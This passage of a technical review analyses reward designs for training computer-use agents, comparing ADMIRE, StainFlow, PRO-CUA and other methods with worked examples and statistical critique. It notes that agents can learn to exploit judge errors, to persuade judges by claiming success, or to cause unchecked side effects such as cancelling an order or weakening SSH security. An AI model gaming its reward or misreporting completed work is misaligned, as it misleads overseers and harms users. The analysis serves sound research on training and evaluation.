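| 6: click "New address" | Second | 0.285 | 0.36 |
| 7–8: type the street and town | None | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 9: type the postcode | Third | 0.36 | 0.36 |
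| 10: stop without saving | None | 0.225 | 0.225 |

In a successful attempt, an ordinary step receives a reward of 1 and a step that reaches a milestone receives 1.27, so success is still rewarded much more than failure. Failed attempts now receive some reward too, which is useful because a group of eight failures can provide a training signal if they reached different points.

But the base reward depends on the level of progress, not on a change in it, so the mistake is rewarded too. ADMIRE's version of GRPO compares each step's reward with the rewards of all other steps in the group. Suppose the other seven attempts each use all 20 allowed steps without reaching a milestone. With the running count, the decision to stop without saving then gets an advantage of about +4.5, slightly more than the +4.2 for opening the right order. With a success reward alone, neither step would have received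 any signal.

The pseudocode also raises k each time the agent repeats the last milestone. If an agent in a failing attempt clicked "Save" at every step from the tenth to the twentieth, k would reach 14 and the last click would earn about 1.19, more than an ordinary step earns in a successful attempt. A training system based on the pseudocode would need to stop counting at K.

ADMIRE also can't help with a task until the agent has completed it once. It had milestones for 83.8% of tasks by epoch 100 and 92.7% by the end of training, which left out the 7% or so for which partial credit would have been most useful.

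### How much ADMIRE gains

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, which they did not use for training. For the process reward, GPT-4o judged whether each step was helpful.

| Model and reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before this training | 18.1% | 52.1% |
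| Success reward | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 54.3% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 57.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, before this training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Success reward | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 10 points on AndroidWorld is over the models before this training. The gain over a success reward is 4.3 points for both model sizes, which for the larger model means 51 tasks completed instead of 46. Zheng and colleagues mark ADMIRE's results as statistically significant, but with 116 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of more than 4 points. ADMIRE's first place in all four comparisons is more persuasive.

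They also highlight the hardest tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with ADMIRE, 14.3% before training and 9.5% with a success reward. They don't give task counts for the difficulty levels, but all the percentages fit 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard tasks. The hard-task scores would then represent 4, 3 and 2 successes, far too few to conclude that a success reward harms an agent's ability on long tasks.

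The breakdown doesn't match the overall results either. The successes at the three levels add up to the reported 51 for ADMIRE, but to 42 instead of 46 for the success reward and 40 instead of 42 for the process reward. ADMIRE therefore leads the success reward by nine tasks in the breakdown but by five in the overall results.

Of the changes the researchers made to the reward, removing the base reward from failed attempts lowered performance most, so much of ADMIRE's benefit probably comes from partial credit for failures. Extending the base reward to successful attempts also lowered performance. Keeping the milestone weight constant did no harm, and the score on MobileMiniWob++ rose slightly, to 62.0%.

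An initial weight of 0.3 gave the best AndroidWorld score of the weights tested. A weight of 0.9 did worse, probably because the milestone rewards began to outweigh the reward for success. The weights were compared on the same benchmark used for the reported result, so the 44.0% may be slightly inflated, although scores stayed high for weights from 0.3 to 0.75.

It is less clear that the milestones need to adapt. The larger model averaged 52.2% with a fixed list written by people (41.4% on AndroidWorld and 63.0% on MobileMiniWob++) and 52.6% with adaptive milestones. The smaller model averaged 2.3 points higher with adaptive milestones than with the fixed list. In one note-deletion task, an agent with a fixed list rarely reached the later milestones once it had learned a different route, so adaptation may matter more for some tasks than for others. The clearest advantage of adaptive milestones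 is that nobody has to write the lists.

ADMIRE also lengthened each training epoch by only 13% relative to a success reward, compared with 133% for the process reward.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on WebShop and ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter text model. They used GRPO and two related methods, RLOO and DAPO, which also learn from several attempts at the same task. Each cell lists the success rates with a success reward, a process reward and ADMIRE.

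| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% / 51.7% / 57.0% | 75.8% / 76.6% / 78.1% |
| RLOO | 57.0% / 58.6% / 63.3% | 76.1% / 72.7% / 84.4% |
| DAPO | 71.9% / 75.0% / 78.1% | 78.9% / 85.1% / 87.5% |

ADMIRE was best in every case, which is better evidence for it than its results on the hard phone tasks. But on WebShop, changing the training method from GRPO to DAPO with the same success reward added 22 points, while ADMIRE added 6 to 7. The GRPO baseline is also lower than the scores that Feng and colleagues and a later team got with a model of the same size. A developer with a weak baseline might gain more from improving the training method than from adding milestones.

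### Finding the point of failure in a recording

In a failed attempt, ADMIRE credits everything that follows a milestone, so it rewards the lamp agent for stopping too early. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the first wrong step. It uses recorded demonstrations, so it can compare each action with the demonstrator's.

At every step of a recording, the agent proposes eight actions. The system joins the first proposals from all the steps into one artificial trajectory, the second proposals into another, and so on. It then cuts each trajectory at its first invalid action. A click is valid if it lands close enough to the recorded click, and typed text is valid if it overlaps enough with the recorded text. The agent always sees the next recorded screen, whatever it did before, so these trajectories are not real attempts.

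The system then decides how much reward the whole trajectory deserves:

$$R_{\text{target}} = \text{average step score} + \frac{T}{N_{\text{ref}}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$$

T is the length of the trajectory, and N_ref is the length of the demonstration. Invalid steps receive a penalty, and the valid steps before the failure receive the reward needed to bring the total to R_target.

Suppose the agent matches the first nine steps of the 12-step lamp recording and then stops instead of saving. The wrong step counts toward the length, so the target is 9/10 + 10/12, or about 1.73. The stop receives −1 and each of the nine good steps receives about +0.30, ignoring a small extra penalty that depends on length. ADMIRE would give the same stop a reward of +0.225. SOLAR-RL can penalize it because the recording shows that the next action should have been "Save".

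Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 15,000 recordings and compared their SOLAR-RL reward with GRPO using a single reward per trajectory. The average action reward collapsed after about 600 updates under GRPO but kept rising under SOLAR-RL. On recorded tasks that had at least 14 steps and only a general instruction, SOLAR-RL reached about 66% step accuracy, while GRPO stayed at around 58–60%.

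These scores measure agreement with recordings, and Zhou and colleagues give no live result for their GRPO baseline. SOLAR-RL completed an average of 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks across four training runs. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the same base model scored 32.8% before reinforcement learning and 44.0% after training with ADMIRE on Android emulators. The two teams' setups differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they provide little evidence that finding the point of failure in recordings can replace live practice.

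Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their agent never encounters pop-ups, delays or unusual app behaviour that the recordings lack. Like other rewards based on recordings, theirs can also penalize a valid route that the demonstrator did not take, and SOLAR-RL cuts the trajectory where the agent departs from the demonstrated route.

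## Rewarding each step with a model's judgement

SOLAR-RL relies on a person's recording of the correct steps to find the wrong step in an attempt. A process reward model, usually a vision-language model, reads part of an attempt and scores each step by how much it helps the task. It needs no recording, so a developer can use it on routes that no demonstrator took. However, its scores can be wrong because the model may misread a screen or lack knowledge of the app.

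### What the judge sees, and when

The judge typically receives the instruction, the earlier actions, one or more screenshots and the action it must score. It writes a short analysis and then gives a score, often just "correct" or "incorrect". Many developers prompt a general model to do this, while others train a judge on step labels from people or a stronger model.

Training a model to judge steps does not always make it more accurate. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges on 346 steps that people labelled as good or bad. SE-WSM, a judge with 7 billion parameters trained on 860 attempts at Chrome tasks, was right on 54.9% of the steps. The general model it was built from was right on 55.8% with the same prompt, and calling every step good would have been right on 52.6%.

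Some judges score a step before the agent carries it out, and others score it after the attempt is over. In attempt 4 of the lamp task, the agent opens the newer order. This step can look reasonable beforehand because the entry is for a desk lamp. A judge that is also given the later screens can check the order date and detect that the agent never went back.

*CUARewardBench* compares a prompt that shows the attempt only up to the current step with one that shows all of it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists newer results for GPT-5. Each cell gives the result for the partial attempt, then for the whole one.

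| Judge | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | All steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.8% → 67.8% | 41.5% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 64.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 89.0% → 66.1% | 44.5% → 67.7% | 67.9% → 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92.3% → 64.8% | 61.6% → 86.0% | 77.7% → 74.9% |

When the judges saw the whole attempt, they caught far more bad steps but also rejected more good ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The prompt for whole attempts also includes questions about redundant steps and the first error, which may make a judge stricter regardless of how much of the attempt it sees.

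### PRO-CUA: comparing actions on the same screen

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang et al., 2026) uses a judge that scores actions before they are taken. The current agent first attempts 256 web tasks, and the system saves the states it passes through. Each state contains the instruction, the earlier actions and the current screenshot. The agent then proposes several new actions at each saved state. The judge marks each action correct or incorrect, and GRPO compares them with each other. The updated agent collects new states, and the cycle runs ten times.

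The system never carries out these proposals, which saves a lot of time on live websites. The judge receives a screenshot with the click's target marked in red and predicts what the click would do. Its instructions are to reject any action that aims at the wrong element, repeats earlier work, makes no progress or is clearly worse than another possible action.

Suppose the lamp agent is at the top of the orders page and makes eight proposals, five to scroll on and three to open the newer order. If the judge marks them all correctly, each scroll gets an advantage of +0.77 and each misclick gets −1.29, regardless of what happens later in any attempt. With a success reward, the same misclick could get a positive advantage because one attempt recovered from it. GiGPO also compares actions from the same screen, but only after several attempts have reached that screen.

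He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL and compared PRO-CUA with two other methods. One imitates the agent's own successful attempts. The other takes states from those attempts and rewards proposals that match the action the agent took in each state.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
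| Imitating successes | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Matching successful actions | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Imitating successes | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Matching successful actions | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA's lead is largest on WebVoyager, which is closest to the training tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it is 2 points ahead with the larger model and 1 point behind with the smaller one. The Mind2Web-Live scores are all consistent with a test of 72 tasks, so the leads of 6.9 and 5.6 points there amount to five and four tasks. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a success reward, so it can't show whether PRO-CUA would beat one.

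Most of the judge's lead over action matching apparently came from states in failed attempts, which the judge can score but action matching can't use. He and colleagues attribute the lead to the source of the reward. But when they trained the smaller model only on states from successful attempts, it scored 34.7% on WebVoyager with action matching and 36.6% or 36.8% with the judge's rewards, depending on the judge. Changing the reward therefore accounted for about 2 points of the 7.7-point lead.

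PRO-CUA still discards some failures, because it keeps only attempts in which the agent stopped and gave an answer. It would drop attempt 8, where the agent scrolled until it ran out of steps. This avoids many near-identical states, but it also removes some of the situations where an agent most needs to learn how to get unstuck.

In the control experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-5-mini served as judges. Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70% of proposals and GPT-5-mini about half, yet the resulting agents were equally good. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a lenient judge can work well if it still accepts better actions more often, but the agent learns nothing from a screen where the judge accepts every proposal.

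### StainFlow: collecting evidence from distant steps

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) waits until an attempt is over, then searches the whole attempt for evidence about each step. Its name and central idea come from techniques for tracing marked traffic through a computer network.

A vision-language model, the verifier, first lists items that the task depends on and that a screenshot can show. For the lamp, these might be the 3 March order, the address form and the new address. The verifier then looks for each item on every screen. Item i has a "stain" at step t, a number between 0 and 1 that records how recently and how clearly the item appeared:

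$$s_{t,i} = \begin{cases} c_{t,i} & \text{if the item is visible} \\ \gamma_i\, s_{t-1,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here c is the verifier's confidence that it has recognized the item, and γ sets how fast the stain fades. Hao and colleagues set γ to 0.8 for lasting context, such as the app itself, and to 0.5 for everything else. If the verifier recognizes the 3 March order with a confidence of 0.96 and the order then leaves the screen, its stain falls to 0.48 and then to 0.24.

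A step becomes a candidate key step if any stain is at least 0.9 or has changed at all. Fading counts as a change, so nearly every step qualifies and the verifier has to do most of the selecting. For each candidate, the verifier receives the neighbouring screenshots and others from anywhere in the attempt where the stains of the relevant items were high or changing. On a benchmark of recorded attempts, this evidence spanned an average of more than 10 steps on phones and desktops. The verifier accepts a candidate only if it adds new progress. Its prompt rules out plain navigation, unsaved edits and anything a later screen shows was undone.

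The step reward combines the average stain pₜ, weighted by each item's importance, with a term kₜ that is 1 for an accepted key step and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r_t = 0.4\,p_t + 0.6\,k_t$$

StainFlow standardizes these scores over all the steps of all attempts in the group and adds them to the usual advantage from the success reward:

$$A_t = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \eta\,\frac{\hat r_t-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

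R is the attempt's success reward, μ_R and σ_R are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, and μ_P and σ_P are those for the step scores. The weight η is 0.5. If all eight attempts fail, the first part is zero, but the second can still be higher for better steps than for worse ones.

The following scores are invented, with a mean step score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30.

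| Step in the lamp group | Average stain | Key step | Step score | Advantage from success reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1: click "Save" | 0.9 | Yes | 0.96 | +1.73 | +2.67 |
| Attempt 2: open the newer order | 0.3 | No | 0.12 | +1.73 | +1.27 |
| Attempt 3: open the 3 March order | 0.5 | Yes | 0.80 | −0.58 | +0.09 |
| Attempt 3: stop without saving | 0.9 | No | 0.36 | −0.58 | −0.64 |

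Training no longer penalizes the correct click in attempt 3 for the later mistake. The misclick in attempt 2 gets less credit than before, but training still makes it more likely. At a weight of 0.5, its step score would have to be almost 3.5 standard deviations below the mean to cancel the credit from the successful ending.

The stain term also gives the same score to saving a completed form and abandoning it, because in the paper's formulas it depends on the screen where the agent chose its action, not the screen that followed. Only the key-step term can distinguish the two actions.

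### One model trained under five rewards

In the most direct comparison of these methods, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld's phone tasks with a success reward alone and with four kinds of step score added to it.

GUI-Critic-R1, a model trained as a critic, judges a step from the action and the current screenshot. ADMIRE takes milestones from earlier successful attempts. OS-Themis uses four prompted agents to propose, select and check milestones after each attempt. The step-scoring methods in this table used Qwen3.5-27B, the larger of two verifiers, except for GUI-Critic-R1, which does its own judging. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so each is worth 0.86 points.

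| Training | Success rate | Tasks completed | Lead over success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.28% | 56 | −7 |
| Success reward | 54.31% | 63 | – |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 56.03% | 65 | +2 |
| ADMIRE | 57.76% | 67 | +4 |
| OS-Themis | 60.34% | 70 | +7 |
| StainFlow | 62.28% | about 72 | about +9 |

StainFlow's score does not match a whole number of successes out of 116 tasks, since 72 successes would give 62.07% and 73 would give 62.93%. It would match 71 successes out of 114 tasks, or an average of 72.25 successes out of 116 over four test runs. Hao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

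The paper also reports only one result for each setup, without error bars. Its statement on statistical significance mentions only fixed random seeds, which don't show how much the results vary between runs.

Each of these scores has a standard error of about five tasks, even without any variation in training. Because all the agents attempted the same tasks, a more sensitive test would count only those where one agent succeeded and the other failed. StainFlow's nine-task lead over the success reward would pass the usual 5% threshold if there were at most 17 such tasks (with 17, the split would be 13 to 4). Hao and colleagues don't report the task-by-task results needed to check this. The two-task lead over OS-Themis can't pass this test, whatever the split.

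Larger tests would help. If attempts were independent, a study would need roughly 600 per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, and about 10,000 per agent for a difference of 1.9 points, the gap between StainFlow and OS-Themis.

The experiment provides better evidence for step scores in general than for StainFlow in particular. Hao and colleagues give success rates for 13 training runs that used step scores, including those with the smaller verifier and several variants of StainFlow. The worst of the resulting agents completed 65 tasks, compared with 63 for the agent trained on the success reward alone. But all 13 comparisons use the same success-reward run, so if that run was unlucky, every step-scoring method looks better than it is.

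The ranking also depends on how the researchers adapted the competing methods. They gave ADMIRE's milestone steps a reward of 1 and all other steps 0. This left out the base reward for failed attempts, which mattered most in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments. The training tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks, with different details, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar kinds of task.

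With the smaller verifier, Qwen3.5-9B, StainFlow completed 70 tasks, OS-Themis 68 and ADMIRE 66, the same order as before. The researchers used this verifier to choose StainFlow's settings. They tried values of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the weight η, and 0.5 worked best. When the stain term's share of the step score was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, StainFlow completed 69, 70, 68 and 66 tasks respectively. A moderate weight seems sensible, but differences of one or two tasks are too small to identify the best one. Choosing the settings on the test benchmark may also have inflated StainFlow's score slightly.

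Hao and colleagues also point to the gap between the average step reward in successful and failed attempts, which is 0.42 for StainFlow and 0.09 for OS-Themis. But this gap is a poor guide to a reward's value. GUI-Critic-R1 has a gap of 0.28, yet its agent completed five fewer tasks than the OS-Themis agent. Training also standardizes the step scores, so their original scale doesn't matter.

StainFlow makes at most two verifier calls per step, one to read the screen and one to check a candidate. Eight attempts of 20 steps could need 320 calls, while a success reward needs eight runs of a script. The screen-reading calls can run while the agent is working. OS-Themis has to wait until the attempt is complete and then judge its steps repeatedly. Hao and colleagues describe this as more expensive but give no timings.

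### RLAnything: training the judge as well

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train the judge alongside the agent. The judge sees a summary of the earlier actions, the action in question and the screenshots before and after it. It votes three times on each step, with +1 for good and −1 for bad. The step's reward is

$$R_t = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_{t,j}$$

where O is +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, S is a vote, and λ is normally 1. Steps in successful attempts therefore earn between 0 and 2, and steps in failed ones between −2 and 0. The system compares each step with the steps that have the same number in the other attempts. This is a rough match. Step 5 of lamp attempt 1 clicks "Change address", while step 5 of attempt 2 is still scrolling through the orders page after the detour.

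The judge receives a reward of Rₜ × S for each vote, and the system standardizes these rewards over the three votes on a step. If the votes are split and λ is 1, Rₜ always has the same sign as the outcome, so the judge learns to call the step good if the attempt succeeded and bad if it failed. It would be trained to reject the correct click in attempt 3. It would learn that click's value only if attempts that include it succeed more often overall.

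Wang and colleagues compared the combined reward with a success reward alone on OSWorld and on the household simulation ALFWorld. Their training curves show a higher success rate with the combined reward in both. The trained judge's votes alone also did better than the success reward alone. Checking scripts are still necessary, because the judge was trained on their results.

On ALFWorld, the agent's average success rate over three runs was 48.0% with λ at ¼, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4. The votes therefore needed a substantial weight, but raising it above 1 did not help further.

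For OSWorld, Wang and colleagues also separately measure the effects of training the judge and of a third component, which makes tasks easier or harder to suit the agent.

| Training | 230 tasks also used in training | 139 tasks from other categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Combined reward, fixed judge | 48.3% | 19.8% |
| Combined reward, trained judge | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained judge and adjusted tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% |

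Most of the improvement came with the fixed judge. Training the judge added 0.2 points on the unfamiliar tasks, less than one task. Over the full training process, the judge's agreement with a stronger model's step labels rose from 86.0% to 91.3%. Its accuracy at predicting whether an attempt would succeed was much lower, rising from 55.2% to 60.4%. A judge can therefore agree with another model about individual steps and still predict outcomes poorly.

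### Judging steps by subgoal

Shang and colleagues developed the newest of these methods. Their judge uses the agent's explanations of its actions to divide a completed attempt into groups of consecutive steps with the same subgoal, such as finding the order or entering the address. It then gives each step two labels, one for whether the action worked and one for whether it helped the subgoal. A fixed table turns the labels into a score: 1 for a completed decisive step, 0.8 for a useful and efficient one, and 0 for anything failed or harmful. The judge scores each group in the same way, then reviews all the groups together. A step's reward is its own score times its group's score.

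Multiplying the two scores matters in attempt 4, where the agent types the correct address into the wrong order. The typing works and serves its immediate subgoal, so it may score 0.8 on its own. If the judge recognizes that the whole group of steps is changing the wrong order, the group scores 0, and the typing's final score is also 0. When the researchers added the two scores instead, the judge's accuracy on *CUARewardBench* fell from 81.3% to 76.9%.

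They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome and two LibreOffice applications, adding the step scores to the success advantage as StainFlow does.

| Training | Success rate, one run | Success rate, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| Success reward | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| With *SeekJudge* step scores | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| With subgoal-based step scores | 40.6% | 34.5% |

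The three-run means are more trustworthy than the single-run scores. The single run scored higher than the mean for every agent and every application, which would be unlikely if the researchers had picked it at random. By the means, subgoal-based scores improved on the success reward by 4.1 points, or about six of what appear to be 140 tasks. Shang and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the training or only the test.

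Scoring each attempt before starting the next reduced the system's rate from 92.3 attempts an hour to 60.3. With the judge running in the background, the rate was 87.9, because the agent didn't have to wait for each score. The judge uses the same amount of computing either way.

### How often the judges are right

The highest accuracy that Shang and colleagues report on *CUARewardBench* is 81.3%, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 and 67.9% for the best judge in the original study. The benchmark deliberately includes good actions that are not obvious and bad ones that look reasonable, so a judge might do better on ordinary steps.

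On the other hand, ordinary attempts contain many more steps that a judge can wrongly reject. On CUAStepBench, which labels every step of an attempt, Shang and colleagues' judge found 57.2% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were errors.

As with noisy success verdicts, training can tolerate a lot of random error. On *CUARewardBench*, this judge accepted 87.8% of good steps and 26.1% of bad ones. If its mistakes were random, the agent would still learn to prefer good actions, but more slowly.

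However, many of the mistakes are systematic. Shang and colleagues examined 63 of them and attributed 41% to a lack of knowledge about the application. For example, the judge treated Chrome's password manager as the place to find cookie settings. It will probably repeat this error whenever the agent looks for those settings, so more training would reinforce the wrong behavior. Agents can also learn to exploit such errors.

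One remedy is to use several judges and keep only unanimous verdicts. The Youtu-Agent Team tried this with three combinations of model and prompt. The judges were right 81.7% of the time when they all called a step good and 85.1% of the time when they all called it bad. But all three agreed on only about 45% of the steps, and the team did not test whether training on only those steps produces a better agent.

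Judging a whole attempt is easier, but still unreliable in difficult cases. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether an agent had completed its task in each of 1,019 attempts that people had already labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, judging 89.7% of attempts correctly. On 284 especially hard attempts, it scored 69.7%, about the same as a judge that always answers "failed" would, because 70% of those attempts had failed.

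The judges were usually too lenient. They accepted failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and the most common mistake was to accept an incomplete task. They also relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while using different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. A judge like this could easily pass attempt 3 if the agent ended by saying it had updated the address.

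GPT-5, which judged whether the agents in PRO-CUA's tests had succeeded, was more balanced. In *OSReward*, it correctly classified 86.8% of successes and 87.9% of failures. General leniency by GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to explain PRO-CUA's gains, but an agent trained on a judge's approval might also have become better at looking successful.

When Sun and colleagues reran a judge on the same attempts with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. Adding more judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

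The most accurate judges are also expensive. At the prices Sun and colleagues used, judging the 1,019 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or 10 cents each. The last round of training for *Qwen-CUA* used up to about two million attempts, so one verdict for each would have cost around $200,000, and scoring every step could cost far more. Sun and colleagues trained two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, that cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the leading models. The larger one was right on 85.6% of all the attempts and 62.7% of the hard ones.

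## Scoring efficiency, side effects and safety apart from success

A judge that is always right about success can still miss damage done along the way. Suppose the lamp agent opens the newer order, aims for "Change address" and hits "Cancel order" instead. It goes back, opens the 3 March order, changes the address correctly and stops after 15 steps. The customer has lost the gift, but a script that checks only the 3 March order gives this run a reward of 1, the same as the clean 12-step run.

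Better credit assignment can't fix this, because the reward contains no information about the gift for any training method to recover. In basic GRPO, both runs get the same positive advantage, so training makes the cancelling click more likely. Even a method that measured each step's exact effect on the chance of success would give the click an advantage of about zero, because the task still succeeded.

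The developer could tighten the success check to require that every other order stay unchanged, but this only covers damage the developer foresees. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an agent asked to create a limited-privilege account by editing the settings for SSH, a remote-login service. The agent also enabled password logins for the whole system, which made the system easier to attack. A script that only looked for the new account would pass this run. A stricter check also gives zero both to a success with a trivial side effect and to a complete failure, whereas a separate reward term can reflect how serious the side effect was.

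### Rewarding speed and persistence

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, trained phone agents with a reward that depends on success and on the number of steps. A vision-language model judges success from the last few screenshots. For an attempt of T steps, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}}\cdot \text{clip}\left(e^{-\lambda T},\, \alpha_{\min},\, \alpha_{\max}\right) & \text{if it succeeds} \\[4pt] -\beta\left(1-\dfrac{T}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

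The clip function keeps the efficiency factor between two limits, and T_max is the maximum number of steps. The paper does not give values for λ, β or the limits. The rewards below are calculated assuming that r_base = 1, λ = 0.05, β = 0.5, T_max = 30 and the limits have no effect.

| Attempt at the lamp task | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 12 | 0.55 |
| Success after a harmless detour | 14 | 0.50 |
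| Success after cancelling the gift | 15 | 0.47 |
| Failure: scrolls until the step limit | 30 | 0 |
| Failure: fills in the right form, stops without saving | 10 | −0.33 |

The efficiency factor should discourage detours, which annoy users and create more chances for error. It also gives GRPO a learning signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. Shi and colleagues penalize early failures more than late ones because, they say, agents trained on sparse rewards often learn to give up early on difficult tasks.

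Both parts create new incentives. Cancelling the gift lowers the agent's reward by 0.02, as much as one extra scroll. In the clean run, the agent scrolls up to check the saved address, and skipping this step would raise the reward for a success by about 5%. Leaving aside the failure penalty, the check therefore raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than that, for example from 90% to at least 95%. Asking the user to confirm an irreversible action also lowers the reward for a success.

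Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in speed, as it can in GiGPO's step comparison. If eight attempts succeed and one is a single step shorter than the others, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, however small λ is.

The failure penalty favours an agent that keeps clicking when it is stuck. If the lamp has already shipped and the shop no longer allows a change of address, the agent should stop and tell the customer. Unless the judge counts that as a success, the agent gets a higher reward for carrying on to the step limit, even if it tries "Cancel order" along the way. The agent had little practice at stopping during training, since Shi and colleagues kept only the 436 of 1,251 generated tasks that a simulation suggested it could solve. They also discarded groups in which every attempt failed. Without this safeguard, the penalty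 would teach the agent to take more steps before failing.

To test the reward, they trained a second set of agents with a plain 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are the success rates on AndroidWorld:

| Model | Before training | Plain success reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 31.5% | 35.5% | 44.8% |

The full reward beat the plain reward by 6.5 and 9.3 points for the two model sizes, or about 8 and 11 of the 116 tasks. Gains at both sizes are encouraging, but each figure comes from one reported result with a standard error of around 4 points. The baseline also looks weak, because the plain reward added only 1.5 points to the smaller model, while Zheng and colleagues gained about 7 points by training the same base model on a success reward.

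Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the efficiency factor, but the plain reward also lacks the penalty for giving up early, and they did not test removing only that penalty. They report success rates but not path lengths or early exits, so it is unclear whether the agents became faster, more persistent or both.

### Separating execution from outcome

An agent can also do everything right and still fail, for example because a website blocks it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, handle such cases with two separate scores. Their Universal Verifier first uses the instruction to write a rubric, a list of criteria worth a certain number of points each. It then reads the attempt and calculates an execution score:

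$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on those criteria}}$$

Separately, it gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Applied to the lamp task, the two scores would work roughly like this:

| What happened | Execution score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the right address and nothing else | Full | Success |
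| The shop demanded a login code that the agent did not have, and the agent said so | Full | Failure |
| The agent changed the address on the newer order | Loses points for choosing the wrong order | Failure |
| The agent changed the right address but cancelled the gift | Loses points according to the harm | Failure |

The clearest disagreement is in the second row, where *MobileGUI-RL* would penalize the agent for stopping early, while the execution score gives it full credit because the obstacle was outside its control. The verifier treats login walls, sold-out products and CAPTCHAs (tests to keep out bots) the same way, but it deducts points for giving up after one failed try or claiming success without evidence.

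The execution score also penalizes each mistake only once. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the choice, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth. This makes the score useful for diagnosing errors, but risky as the only reward. An agent that typed the correct address into an order for the wrong lamp would still get points for typing it, which it would not get under Shang and colleagues' subgoal-based scoring.

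Side effects need a separate check because a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong. In one attempt, an agent asked to compare shipping options for a car part also added the part to the shopping cart. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier recorded 0.2 to 2 side-effect errors per 100 attempts, compared with 40 to 108 hallucinations. A reward term for side effects would therefore rarely apply on tasks like these, so an agent would need many attempts to learn from it.

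Success rates differ greatly depending on whether they measure execution or outcome. With a pass set at an execution score of at least 0.8, GPT-5 passed 63.5% of its attempts on WebTailBench but achieved the user's goal in only 39.9%. The gap was at least 8 percentage points for every agent and benchmark. Not all of it comes from obstacles, because an attempt can lose up to a fifth of its points and still pass on execution.

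### Do people agree with the two scores?

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human judgements on two sets of attempts. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The outside annotators judged each attempt before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning.

| Comparison | Outcome | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and in-house experts, 140 attempts | 0.64 | 0.59 |
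| Verifier and outside annotators, 106 attempts, before | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Verifier and outside annotators, after | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Two outside annotators with each other, before | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Two outside annotators with each other, after | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The paper's main claim is that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this was true only after the annotators had seen the verifier's reasoning. Before that, they agreed with each other much more (0.57) than with the verifier (0.39).

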